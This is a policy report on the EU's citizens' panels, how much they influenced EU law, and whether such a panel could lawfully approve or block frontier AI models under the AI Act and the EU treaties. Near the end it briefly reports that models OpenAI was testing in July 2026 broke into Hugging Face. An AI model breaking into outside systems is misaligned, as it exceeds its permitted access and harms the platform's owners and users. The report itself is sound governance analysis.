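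The match also weakened in November 2025, when the Court of Justice annulled the directive's list of criteria, which included the cost of living. The court found that the list interfered too directly in setting pay, which the treaties leave to the member states. Most of the rest of the directive survived.

#### Mental health

Mental health offers the strongest evidence that the proposals influenced EU policy. In June 2022 the Commission named it as an area where the Conference had proposed new work. A year later the Commission adopted "a comprehensive approach to mental health", citing a measure to improve understanding of mental illness and how to address it. The Council also described the plan as follow-up to the Conference.

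Even here, the Conference was probably not the only cause of the mental health strategy. The Commission already had a programme on chronic diseases that covered mental health, and the pandemic had drawn attention to the subject. The strategy provided funding for projects but did not oblige any country to treat more patients.

These three examples are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of the 326 measures the citizens influenced. They do suggest that the panels' influence is easiest to see where the Commission could act alone and cheaply, since the binding laws were already under way.

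### Climate and energy

Nils Meyer-Ohlendorf of the Ecologic Institute, a think tank in Berlin, looked more systematically at the recommendations on climate and energy. In *The Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022), he concludes that they were unlikely to shape EU policy. Most were too vague or repeated what the EU was already doing, and some, such as Panel 3's recommendation to extend protected natural areas, asked for less than existing law required.

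He lists a few exceptions that could have made a difference, including redirecting farm subsidies towards sustainable agriculture, limiting advertising for environmentally harmful products, phasing out intensive animal farming and using majority voting on energy taxes. But the Plenary had already removed the phase-out of intensive farming, and majority voting depends on governments that have so far refused to give up their vetoes.

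Meyer-Ohlendorf also points out that the Conference did not address some of the hardest questions, such as when to end coal burning, fossil fuel subsidies or short flights (Panel 3 had rejected a limit on short flights). His judgement is a forecast made seven months after the Conference, and he did not trace later laws back to the panels. Still, it fits the Commission's own list, where most of the climate entries were policies the Commission had already launched, proposed or planned.

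### What the institutions had promised

The Joint Declaration committed the institutions only to examining how to follow up on the results, and they did so, in the Council's case measure by measure. It did not require them to carry out any proposal or to explain why they rejected one. The Plenary proposed requiring such explanations after future assemblies, but that proposal was not binding either. Von der Leyen had earlier promised legislation, but her promise was political and left her to decide where legislation was appropriate.

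The citizens who felt misled in December 2022 nevertheless had good reason to. Meyer-Ohlendorf criticises politicians for talking as if "the citizens of Europe" had spoken and the institutions now had to act. He thinks they should have said plainly that the panels were advisory bodies and not substitute parliaments. Because they did not, people who had given up three weekends expected more than the institutions had agreed to.

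A year after the Conference, Nicolai von Ondarza of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Table.Media that he saw "virtually no presentable results" (*One year after the Future Conference*, 2023). That is still a fair description of treaty reform. It is a little harsh as a description of ordinary policy, since the Commission did take up some new subjects and the proposals gave it an extra argument for laws it already wanted. But there is no sign that the panels stopped the institutions from doing something they had decided to do, and a body that approves AI models would need that power.

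Of the panels' recommendations, Panel 2's request for regular citizens' assemblies had the most visible effect. In June 2022 the Commission announced that it would hold new panels before some of its important proposals, and the first met that December. The Commission set these panels up by its own decision, without the binding law that Panel 2 had wanted, and it kept the power to decide when to hold them and what to ask.

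## Did the panels become a lasting part of EU decision-making?

At the Conference's closing ceremony in May 2022, Ursula von der Leyen told the panel members that their form of democracy "should become part of the way we make policy". The Commission has since held nine more panels, about one every five months. Panel 2 had asked for an assembly every 12 to 18 months, guaranteed by a binding law. The Commission has held panels more often than that, but the EU has not passed such a law.

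The new panels are smaller, with about 150 people from all 27 countries. They spend three weekends on one subject, the first and last in Brussels and the second online. The Commission chooses the subject and receives the panel's conclusions. Three researchers observed the first three panels and interviewed the organisers for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023), which describes the method as practically a "copy and paste" of the Conference's. The Commission was in a hurry, and one official told the researchers it was no time to experiment.

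| Subject | Sessions | Recommendations | Policy it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food waste | December 2022 – February 2023 | 23 | Revision of the Waste Framework Directive |
| Virtual worlds | February – April 2023 | 23 | Strategy paper on virtual worlds |
| Learning mobility (studying or training abroad) | March – April 2023 | 21 | Non-binding recommendation to governments |
| Energy efficiency | 2024 | – | Energy efficiency policy |
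| Hatred in society | 2024 | 21 | Future laws and initiatives |
| The EU budget | March – May 2025 | 23 | Budget proposal for 2028–2034 |
| Fairness between generations | Ended November 2025 | – | First EU strategy on the subject |
| Preparedness for crises | March – May 2026 | 20 | Preparedness strategy |
| Democratic resilience | September – November 2026 | 23 | Work following the European Democracy Shield |

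Only the food waste and budget panels were clearly tied to binding legislation. Several others advised on strategies, which commit the EU to much less. The panel on fairness between generations, for example, advised on a strategy that the Commission had yet to develop, according to Agence Europe's *In preparation for first EU strategy for intergenerational fairness* (2025). The preparedness panel's proposals included better warning systems and help for volunteers, as reported in *EU seeks citizens’ support for preparedness* by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy.

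Attendance seems to have improved. The European Commission's *Citizens' Engagement Platform* counts 1,160 participants in the first eight panels, an average of 145 per panel. If that includes only people who attended, the panels were about 3 per cent short of their target, compared with 12 per cent at the Conference's first session.

### What improved and what was lost

Evaluators of the Conference had wanted narrower subjects and better information. The first three Commission panels each had a guiding question tied to a forthcoming policy. Members heard at the start how the EU makes decisions and where their advice would fit in. They also received an information kit on the subject, but it arrived so shortly before the first session that few had time to absorb it. Experts spent more time in the working groups than in 2021.

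Recruitment later changed, but the early panels still had too many highly educated members and too many with a personal interest in the subject. In more than one working group of the virtual worlds panel, around three-quarters said they worked in IT or had studied it. Food waste panellists received their invitations only two weeks before the first session, which made it hard for carers and weekend workers to attend.

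By 2025 the Commission was sending recruiters from door to door. For the 2026 panel on democratic resilience, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, sent recruiters to 150 randomly selected locations between 22 May and 7 June, more than three months before the first session. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026), the recruiters built a pool of interested people, and a random draw then produced a group that reflected the population in gender, education, occupation and type of area. This is the two-stage selection that the Conference lacked, though people can still refuse at the door.

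Other changes reduced the citizens' influence. In 2021 the members of Panel 1 chose their own topics within a very wide field, but the later panel on food waste could not change its subject. Bertelsmann Stiftung calls the choice of the first three subjects "entirely political". The Commission wanted policy files that were due by mid-2023, would interest citizens and were sure to give practical results. It picked none of its flagship policies, such as the migration pact.

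The department responsible for each policy also had a large say in what panel members heard. A Knowledge Committee of five to eight people wrote the guiding question and selected the speakers. The department had at least one seat on the committee and chose its other members, with varying amounts of help from the contractors who ran the panel. The speakers on food waste and learning mobility tended to have ties to the Commission or a stake in the result. The virtual worlds panel heard a wider range of views, including those of a visual artist, although the artist had less time than the other speakers and took no questions.

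After the Conference, the Commission ran the panels alone, without Parliament and the Council as partners, because the treaties give it almost all the power to propose laws. Members of Parliament criticised it for acting alone. The new panels also had no ambassadors, so nobody from a panel sits with politicians while they negotiate. Losing the ambassadors also had a benefit. They had sat in the Conference Plenary, where politicians rewrote the recommendations, whereas the Commission now gets the text directly from the citizens.

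The panels also lost the power to reject a draft. At the Conference, a recommendation needed 70 per cent of the votes cast. Members of the first three Commission panels rated each text on a scale such as 1 to 6, and every text went forward whatever its score. Some members of the learning mobility panel asked what the vote was for. The ratings show the Commission how much support each idea has, which a list of adopted texts does not. But a dozen people could write a recommendation that most of the panel disliked, and the Commission would still receive it as the panel's work. This makes the Commission panels a weaker precedent for approving AI models than the Conference panels, which at least had experience of rejecting drafts.

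Each of these panels had 12 working groups, which had little contact with each other. Near the end, several groups discovered that they had written much the same recommendation, which frustrated the members. The Commission took the overlap as a sign that the deliberation had worked, since people with the same information had reached similar conclusions. But the Commission's own department had supplied much of that information, which weakens this argument.

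Mixing the groups would have avoided the duplication but raised the cost of interpretation, which the Commission named as one of its main constraints. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes the panels as an "already expensive exercise", and most of its proposed improvements, such as a fourth weekend, would add to the cost.

The Commission also spent money on publicity, bringing more than 40 journalists to Brussels for the final sessions on virtual worlds and learning mobility, but very little coverage followed. The researchers say this was because the subjects were too minor to start a public debate.

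### The food waste panel

The food waste panel has the most complete record of the nine, because the related law has since gone through the whole legislative process.

The Commission wanted to give every country a binding target for cutting food waste. It consulted the public between May and August 2022, and the panel met for the first time that December. By then the draft was too far advanced for citizens to influence the size of the targets, so the organisers instead asked them what governments, businesses and citizens should do "to step up the effort to reduce food waste".

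Members finished on 12 February 2023 with 23 recommendations on cooperation along the food supply chain, initiatives by food businesses, and consumer behaviour. On the last day, experts from the Commission's health and food department rewrote one recommendation just before the vote, and members had too little time to discuss the changes. According to The Brussels Times' *European citizens' panel puts forward recommendations to reduce food waste* (2023), the Commission then said that all 23 had the same weight. This made members' ratings of each text rather pointless.

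The Commission published its proposal on 5 July 2023, together with the panel's report. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' ideas against food waste* reports that the Commission has since said the recommendations went directly into the proposal. But in the Commission's own 2023 impact assessment, officials wrote that the recommendations had a "broader scope than the current initiative" and would help member states meet the targets later.

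Officials told the Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers that they had also used the panel's results as evidence when choosing between policy options. The researchers still conclude that the effect on this law was "rather limited", and the documents support that conclusion. The departments involved were by then promoting the panels inside the Commission, so they had a reason to emphasise the panel's influence.

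Parliament and the Council took until September 2025 to adopt the law. By 2030, countries must cut food waste by 10 per cent in processing and manufacturing, and by 30 per cent per person in shops, restaurants and homes. The Commission had proposed these same targets, though Parliament had at first wanted higher ones. The environmental network Zero Waste Europe complains in *Waste Framework Directive* (2025) that Parliament's more ambitious position was lost because of the political shift after the 2024 elections, and that governments blocked stronger measures.

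No one from the panel took part in that argument. Members could not have claimed to speak for the panel on the targets anyway, because the Commission had never asked it about them. Governments have until 17 June 2027, more than four years after the panel's last session, to write the directive into national law, according to EUROPEN's *Waste Framework Directive (targeted) review completed* (2025).

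### The budget panel

In 2025 the Commission gave a panel a much bigger subject, its proposal for an EU budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. It asked the members which priorities and projects the EU should fund to benefit Europeans most in the long run.

Their main recommendation was a "strong future-ready EU Budget". They said it should be flexible, transparent and efficient, reduce inequality, strengthen competitiveness, and leave more to the regions while keeping strong oversight in Brussels. Another 22 recommendations covered particular fields, including defence, mental health, small farms and cybersecurity.

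The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) prints all the recommendations. In Recommendation 14, on digital technologies, "including AI", members asked for EU money to make digital skills accessible to everyone. They added in their justification that technology should protect personal data and children, and should not undermine people's "intellectual capacities and free will". In Recommendation 15, they asked the EU to fund its own software, hardware and recycling so that it depends less on others. Members did not discuss in these texts whether some AI systems might be too dangerous to build.

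The European Commission claims on its web page *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget* that the panel's insights "profoundly shaped" its proposal. The timing makes this hard to believe. The panel finished on 18 May and the Commission published its proposal on 16 July, 59 days later. Officials could have adjusted some details in that time, but they must already have settled the structure of a seven-year budget. The examples on the page are also very broad, such as more flexibility, more money for defence and more support for education. The panel's main recommendation was so general that it would have fitted almost any budget the Commission was likely to propose.

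The citizens had also been more specific than the Commission's annex suggests. In the panel's report, each recommendation came with a goal, a justification and a list of possible actions. The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens' Panel recommendations* (2025) points out that the Commission left out the actions when it attached the recommendations to its budget. When the newspaper asked which recommendations had become concrete proposals, the Commission gave no examples.

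The economists Marco Buti, who used to run the Commission's economics department, and George Papaconstantinou, a former Greek finance minister, were more positive. In *Squaring the circle of the next European Union budget* (2025), they conclude that involving citizens directly can be positive even on a technical and complex subject. The panel's texts partly support this. Members recognised, for instance, that growing crops for energy can compete with growing food, and said which should come first on fertile land. But they only had to say what the EU should pay for, not what it should give up in return. Deciding what to give up is usually the hardest part of a budget, and would be just as hard in a decision to hold back a useful but risky AI model.

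### The panel on democratic resilience

The latest panel began on 18 September 2026 with two questions. One was "How can we make our democracies stronger and more resilient, together?" The other was what the EU should do so that everyone can take part in democracy and shape it. These questions are almost as broad as Panel 2's subjects in 2021. Together with the budget panel, they suggest that the Commission has partly abandoned the narrow questions of 2023.

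Because the question was broad, members had some control over the agenda. During the first weekend they settled on four priorities: civic education, the gap between citizens and institutions, information and technology, and social cohesion. They developed these online in October with experts' help and finished the recommendations in Brussels in November. Ideas also came from more than 500 local events and an online debate.

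Mehr Demokratie lists "the challenges of AI and digital sovereignty" under information and technology, beside media literacy and independent media. Digital or technological sovereignty usually means Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign companies. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* includes both subjects among the main topics of discussion, along with safe social media and reliable information.

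The 23 final recommendations fall into four groups that closely follow the September priorities. The Brussels Times reports that the group on information and technology covers reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. AI therefore seems to have mattered to the panel mainly because of its effect on what people see and believe online. The Conference's panels had treated it similarly. Neither the newspaper nor the Commission mentions a recommendation about controlling the most powerful models. That is unsurprising given the subject, and it doesn't mean the members would have opposed one.

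Three days before the panel finished, the Commission said in *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy* that the results would "feed directly" into its work on democracy, building on the European Democracy Shield. It did not name a law or set a deadline. The Shield is a strategy against threats to democracy, including disinformation and interference in elections. The Commission had presented it in November 2025, ten months before the panel first met. Von der Leyen had promised in 2022 to consult citizens before making important proposals, but here the Commission consulted them after it had chosen its strategy, so they could influence only how it was carried out.

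Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president whose portfolio covers democracy and technology, including AI, received the recommendations. She praised them for agreeing with the Commission, saying that they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. By early December it was too soon to know whether any of the 23 recommendations would change the Commission's plans.

### Legal status and the case for something permanent

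The European Commission's *Closing Session of the European Citizens’ Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society* calls the panels "a regular feature of democratic life in the EU", but no EU treaty or law requires the Commission to hold them. They rest on the promise it made in June 2022, in its response to the Conference.

The Commission does not have to reply to the panels' recommendations. By contrast, if a million people sign a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition for a new law, the Commission must explain within six months what it will do and why. Members of the budget panel were invited to a feedback event on 6 February 2026, almost nine months after they had finished, where officials explained how the budget proposal reflected their work.

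In 2023 the Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers doubted that the panels would survive the 2024 European elections. The panels did survive, and four have been held since. But von der Leyen, who created them, won a second term in 2024, so no new Commission president has yet had to decide whether to keep them.

The researchers want the Commission to write the panels into its guidelines for preparing laws, with rules on when to hold one and how to respond to it. They want panels to meet during the public consultation, before officials have made the main choices, and to deal only with flagship proposals that strongly affect the public. This would probably mean fewer panels than now, on more important subjects. Citizens could also regain some influence over the agenda if a panel deliberated on the subject of a successful Citizens' Initiative. The researchers suggest that politicians from all levels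 of government could meet randomly selected citizens every five years to discuss the EU's priorities for the next term.

Some campaigners would go further and set up a permanent assembly. The Democratic Odyssey, an alliance of academics and civil society groups, has been promoting a people's assembly for Europe with rotating members drawn by lot. It opened a pilot assembly in Athens in September 2024. A permanent assembly could meet without waiting for the Commission to call it, and it could check what became of its earlier recommendations. Each of the Commission's panels disbands after its third weekend, and the next one starts with 150 new people and a different subject, so members are badly placed to complain if the Commission ignores them.

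The argument against a standing assembly is that the EU already has a permanent body to represent citizens, the European Parliament, whose members voters can remove. Many of those members would also have to agree to create a rival to Parliament. An assembly that set its own agenda might spend months on a question that no institution was about to decide, whereas the Commission is at least waiting for its panels' recommendations.

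A more modest plan is an agreement between the Commission, Parliament and the Council. This needs no treaty change and can bind the institutions that sign it. The Commission would commit to a fixed procedure for running panels and following up on them. Parliament and the Council would promise to work with the results of any panel that met agreed standards. If such an agreement had been in force in 2023, the governments that resisted tougher food waste rules would have had to take the panel's recommendations into account, but they could still have voted the same way.

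## Could a citizens' panel lawfully approve or block a frontier AI model in the EU?

As of December 2026, developers do not need anyone's approval to release a frontier AI model in the EU, although the AI Act gives them duties and lets the Commission intervene. A citizens' panel therefore has no existing approval power to take over or share. Parliament and the Council would have to create one, and the treaties limit how much of that power they could give to people chosen by lot.

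### What frontier developers have to do

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The amended text, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this rule. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

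The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs. Engineers often estimate this number as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the threshold. With twice as many parameters it would be well above. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable.

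A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), again using their power to legislate for the single market. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. They also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The delay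 does not directly affect the Commission's powers over the models themselves, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not say how much risk may remain. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the procedure. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

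Each signatory writes its own safety framework. For every systemic risk, the company sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and states which tiers it considers acceptable and why. For example, one tier might begin where a model gives a beginner real help in making a known poison. The company then tests its model, adds a safety margin and decides whether to continue developing, releasing or using it. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on the model, and can object to them, but the company doesn't have to wait for the Office's consent.

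The developer therefore makes the value judgement about which citizens have the best claim to be heard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies also decide which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing how companies make them.

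Leaving the first judgement to developers has some merit. They know their models best, and a regulator that wrote the limits itself might find it awkward to punish a company that stayed within them but still caused harm. But a company earns money from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to set loose limits. A panel could say what limits the public would accept without taking a decision away from any public authority.

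### The power to intervene is not a power to approve

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require changes and impose fines. It can ask for mitigation when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

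The Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and can alert it to a dangerous model.

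The Office could in principle ask a company to hold a model back before launch, but it has to find grounds to do so. If it is short of staff or still unsure, the release goes ahead. Under an approval system, the model would stay off the market until the regulator was satisfied, so a staff shortage or uncertainty would delay the release.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a system of that kind in the United States. He introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that independent organisations would test the models. The bill is not law. If it passed, the United States would have something the EU lacks, a decision on each model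 that a citizens' body could advise on or share in making.

The Trump administration already controls some releases without such a law. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as licensing in practice, under a framework the White House has not published. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants public rules and court review. A citizens' panel with power over models would need the same safeguards, because choosing its members at random does not protect a company from an arbitrary decision.

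### What the treaties allow

Article 10 of the Treaty on European Union bases the Union on representative democracy. Citizens are represented directly in the European Parliament, and through their governments in the Council and the European Council. The article also gives every citizen the right to participate in the Union's democratic life. Article 11 requires the institutions to let citizens make their views known and requires the Commission to consult widely.

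An advisory panel fits easily within these articles. A panel with the power to make binding decisions is harder to reconcile with them, because its members would exercise public power outside the two channels of representation that Article 10 describes. Supporters could reply that no article explicitly forbids such a panel, and that the right to participate would mean little if it never included a share in a decision. No EU court has had to rule on whether such a panel would be lawful.

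The more definite obstacle is the Court of Justice's case law on delegation, which began with a 1958 ruling. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two bodies set up under Belgian private law run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges it had to pay and won. The court held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it can check the results against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate would then be making policy for which the authority was responsible.

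The court has since become more flexible. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency, ESMA, to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. ESMA could impose a ban only if markets or financial stability were under threat and national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and a ban expired after three months unless renewed. These conditions limited the agency's discretion and made it possible for a court to review its decisions.

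Deciding whether 450 million people should accept the risks of an AI model involves much more discretion. Legislators could reduce it by listing grounds for refusal, such as a finding that the model substantially helps beginners build biological weapons. But experts could then answer most of the remaining questions, leaving little reason to ask citizens. Tighter legal limits would make the panel easier to defend in court but give its members less room to apply their values.

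One way round this is for the Commission to take formal responsibility for the panel's decision. When a large bank in the euro area is about to fail, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board draws up a plan for it, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse or object to the parts that involve discretion. In 2017 the board arranged the sale of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same morning. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission's endorsement had made the plan legally binding. A panel's decision on an AI model could work the same way, but the Commission would have to be free to reject it, because the treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from any other body.

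The institutions must also give reasons for binding decisions so that courts can review them. The Conference's panels wrote a justification for each recommendation they adopted, but they gave no reasons when a draft fell short of 70 per cent. A company whose model was rejected in such a vote would be entitled to the reasons as well as the result.

National security is a further limit, because under Article 4 of the treaty it remains each member state's sole responsibility. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU can still regulate a commercial model that could help attackers, just as it regulates explosives on sale to the public, but its decision could not prevent a national intelligence service from using a model. Governments can also withhold information if they believe disclosing it would harm their essential security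 interests, so a panel might have to judge the danger of cyberattacks without seeing what the intelligence services know.

### How the EU approves genetically modified crops

The EU already decides, product by product, whether to allow one technology that divides the public. Anyone who wants to sell or grow a genetically modified (GM) crop in the EU must first get authorisation. For GM food and animal feed, the procedure since 2003 has been as follows:

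1. The company submits its data through a national authority.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks and publishes a scientific opinion, on which the public has 30 days to comment.
3. The Commission drafts a decision to authorise or refuse the product. It must take account of EFSA's opinion and may consider "other legitimate factors". If it departs from the opinion, it must explain why.
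4. Officials from the national governments vote on the draft. They need a qualified majority, counted by both countries and population, to approve or reject it.
5. If they reach neither, the Commission can send the draft to an appeal committee of more senior officials. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission decides alone.

The legislators expected the Commission to decide alone only rarely, but this became normal. In 2015 the Commission reported that it had adopted every authorisation under the 2003 rules without the support of a qualified majority of governments. Some governments oppose GM products on principle, others follow EFSA, and several abstain because of public opinion at home. The Commission usually follows the scientific advice and is blamed for the decision.

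This can go badly, as it did with 1507, an insect-resistant maize that the American seed company Pioneer applied to grow in 2001. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to move the application forward. When governments discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the then 28 opposed the crop and only five supported it, but the 19 did not have enough votes for a qualified majority against it. Under the rules, the Commission was then supposed to approve the maize, but it still did not.

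Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the cultivation of an authorised GM crop on their territory for reasons such as land use or farming policy, as long as these do not contradict EFSA's risk assessment. Nineteen countries used the first opportunity to exclude all or part of their territory. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed, but Parliament rejected it by a large majority, partly because members did not see how it could work without border controls.

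An AI model is much more like the food than the crop. An inspector can find a field of maize, but people can use an online service from another country and copy a model's published weights in minutes. National opt-outs would therefore be a poor way to settle disagreements about frontier models, and the AI Act does not offer them.

A panel could fit into a procedure like this one at three points. It could help set the general standard before any company applied. It could deliberate after the scientific opinion and advise on the "other legitimate factors", which include the value judgements that scientists are not supposed to make. Or the Commission could consult it when governments were deadlocked.

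A panel would be more useful for setting the standard in advance than for resolving a deadlock between governments. Its members would not know which company would gain, and one set of advice could apply to many models. In a deadlock, elected governments have failed to decide, and a clear view from informed citizens would give the Commission something better than its own preference to rely on. But the panel would be joining the dispute at its most bitter, and a government that had just voted against a product would be unlikely to accept that 150 people had consented on its country's behalf.

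EFSA also has guidance on what evidence a company must submit for a GM crop and how to assess that evidence, whereas there are no agreed thresholds for severe AI risk. An approval system for AI would need such a standard even if it didn't involve citizens.

### Four designs for a panel

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades democratic processes by how much power an authority gives up. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 citizens inform it. At level 2 they make a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance. At level 3 their decision is binding, and at level 4 a binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met. At level 5 citizens also control when and how these processes take place.

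Four possible designs for an EU panel compare as follows:

| Design | Level | Legal change | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on risk limits | 1 | None | The code of practice, companies' own limits and the AI Office's priorities |
| Advice with a duty to reply | 1 | A promise by the Commission, or an amendment to the AI Act | The same, with public reasons for any refusal |
| Delaying veto | About 2 | An amendment to the AI Act | The date of a model's release in the EU |
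| Binding decision | 3 or 4 | A new approval system and probably treaty change | Whether a company can release a model in the EU |

The Commission could already set up a panel to give **advice on risk limits**, in the same way that it has set up nine panels since the Conference. Members might be asked how much extra risk of a serious cyberattack they would accept in return for better medical research, or which dangers they would reject whatever the benefit. The drafters of the next version of the code could use the answers, and so could the AI Office when it decides whether a company's framework is good enough. The panel would have the same weakness as the food waste and budget panels, because the Commission would choose the question and could ignore the answer.

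A **duty to reply** would make it more embarrassing to ignore the panel. The Commission could promise to answer each recommendation within, say, three months, or Parliament and the Council could write the duty into the AI Act. A legal duty would be stronger because a court could examine a failure to reply. It would also have precedents, since the EU already requires the Commission to explain departures from EFSA's opinions and to answer successful citizens' initiatives. The panel would still be at level 1, because its advice would have no effect by itself.

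For a **delaying veto** to work, legislators would have to make developers wait between submitting their safety report and releasing the model. Suppose the wait were 30 days and a panel could extend it by 60 if 70 per cent of its members voted to. The Commission could lift the extension but would have to publish its reasons. This is close to level 2 because the panel's decision would take effect by default. The veto would have a fair chance of surviving in court if the law defined the grounds for delay, as the ESMA law did for bans on short selling.

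Developers would argue that even a 60-day delay would hurt them badly in a fast-moving market, and their governments might support them. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization over its freeze on new GM approvals, and in 2006 the WTO's judges found that the freeze had caused undue delay. The judges applied rules on food safety and plant health, which do not cover AI models, but the case shows how a delay in Brussels can become a trade dispute. A short time limit and published reasons would make the veto easier to defend.

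A **binding decision** would require two changes. First, the EU would need an approval system for frontier models, which Parliament and the Council could probably create by ordinary legislation, as they did for GM food. Second, the panel would need the power to make the final decision, which would be much harder to grant because of the limits on delegation. Amending the treaties would be the safe way to remove the legal doubt, but the European Council has not answered Parliament's request for a Convention to revise them. The design would reach level 4 if every model above a threshold went to the panel automatically.

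Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels before a process is good enough, because the authority could be bound by a badly made decision. By their criteria, which include representative membership, informed members and resistance to manipulation, the panels of 2021–2022 would not have been ready for a binding vote on an AI model. An advisory panel's mistakes would do less harm, since the authority would not have to follow its advice.

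### How far an EU decision would reach

A refusal under any of these designs would make it illegal to sell the model in the EU, but the developer could still release it in the United States, Japan or Brazil. Europeans would lose the model's benefits but still face much of the harm, since a criminal in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. If the developer published the weights elsewhere, people in Europe could download them.

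EU decisions have sometimes had worldwide effect. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, a deal between two American companies that the American authorities had cleared. The companies could not merge everywhere except Europe, so they gave up. An AI company, however, can easily withhold a model from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama that could process images. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation.

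A panel could probably have more effect outside Europe by setting conditions for approval than by simply approving or blocking a model. If the EU required a safeguard against misuse, a company might build it into the model for all its customers because maintaining two versions costs more.

Training and internal use would be even harder for the EU to control. The duty to notify begins during training, and the EU could in theory require developers to have their training plans approved before it admitted their models. But this would work only on companies that wanted to sell the model in Europe. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and its recitals also exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights. For example, the EU would have nothing to approve if a company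 trained a model in Texas and used it only to design the next one.

That gap already matters. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. A panel with a veto over releases could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

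An advisory panel, though the weakest design, might have the widest reach. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to apply their risk limits when deciding whether to develop, use or release a model. If a panel's advice changed those limits, it could influence training in another country, which a binding vote on EU releases could not do directly. That influence would depend on the companies' cooperation, and they could leave the code.

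Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams could see models before release, but most of the laboratories are in the United States, so the companies would have to agree and the US government would have to allow it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, EU evaluators might have to wait until a model was on sale.

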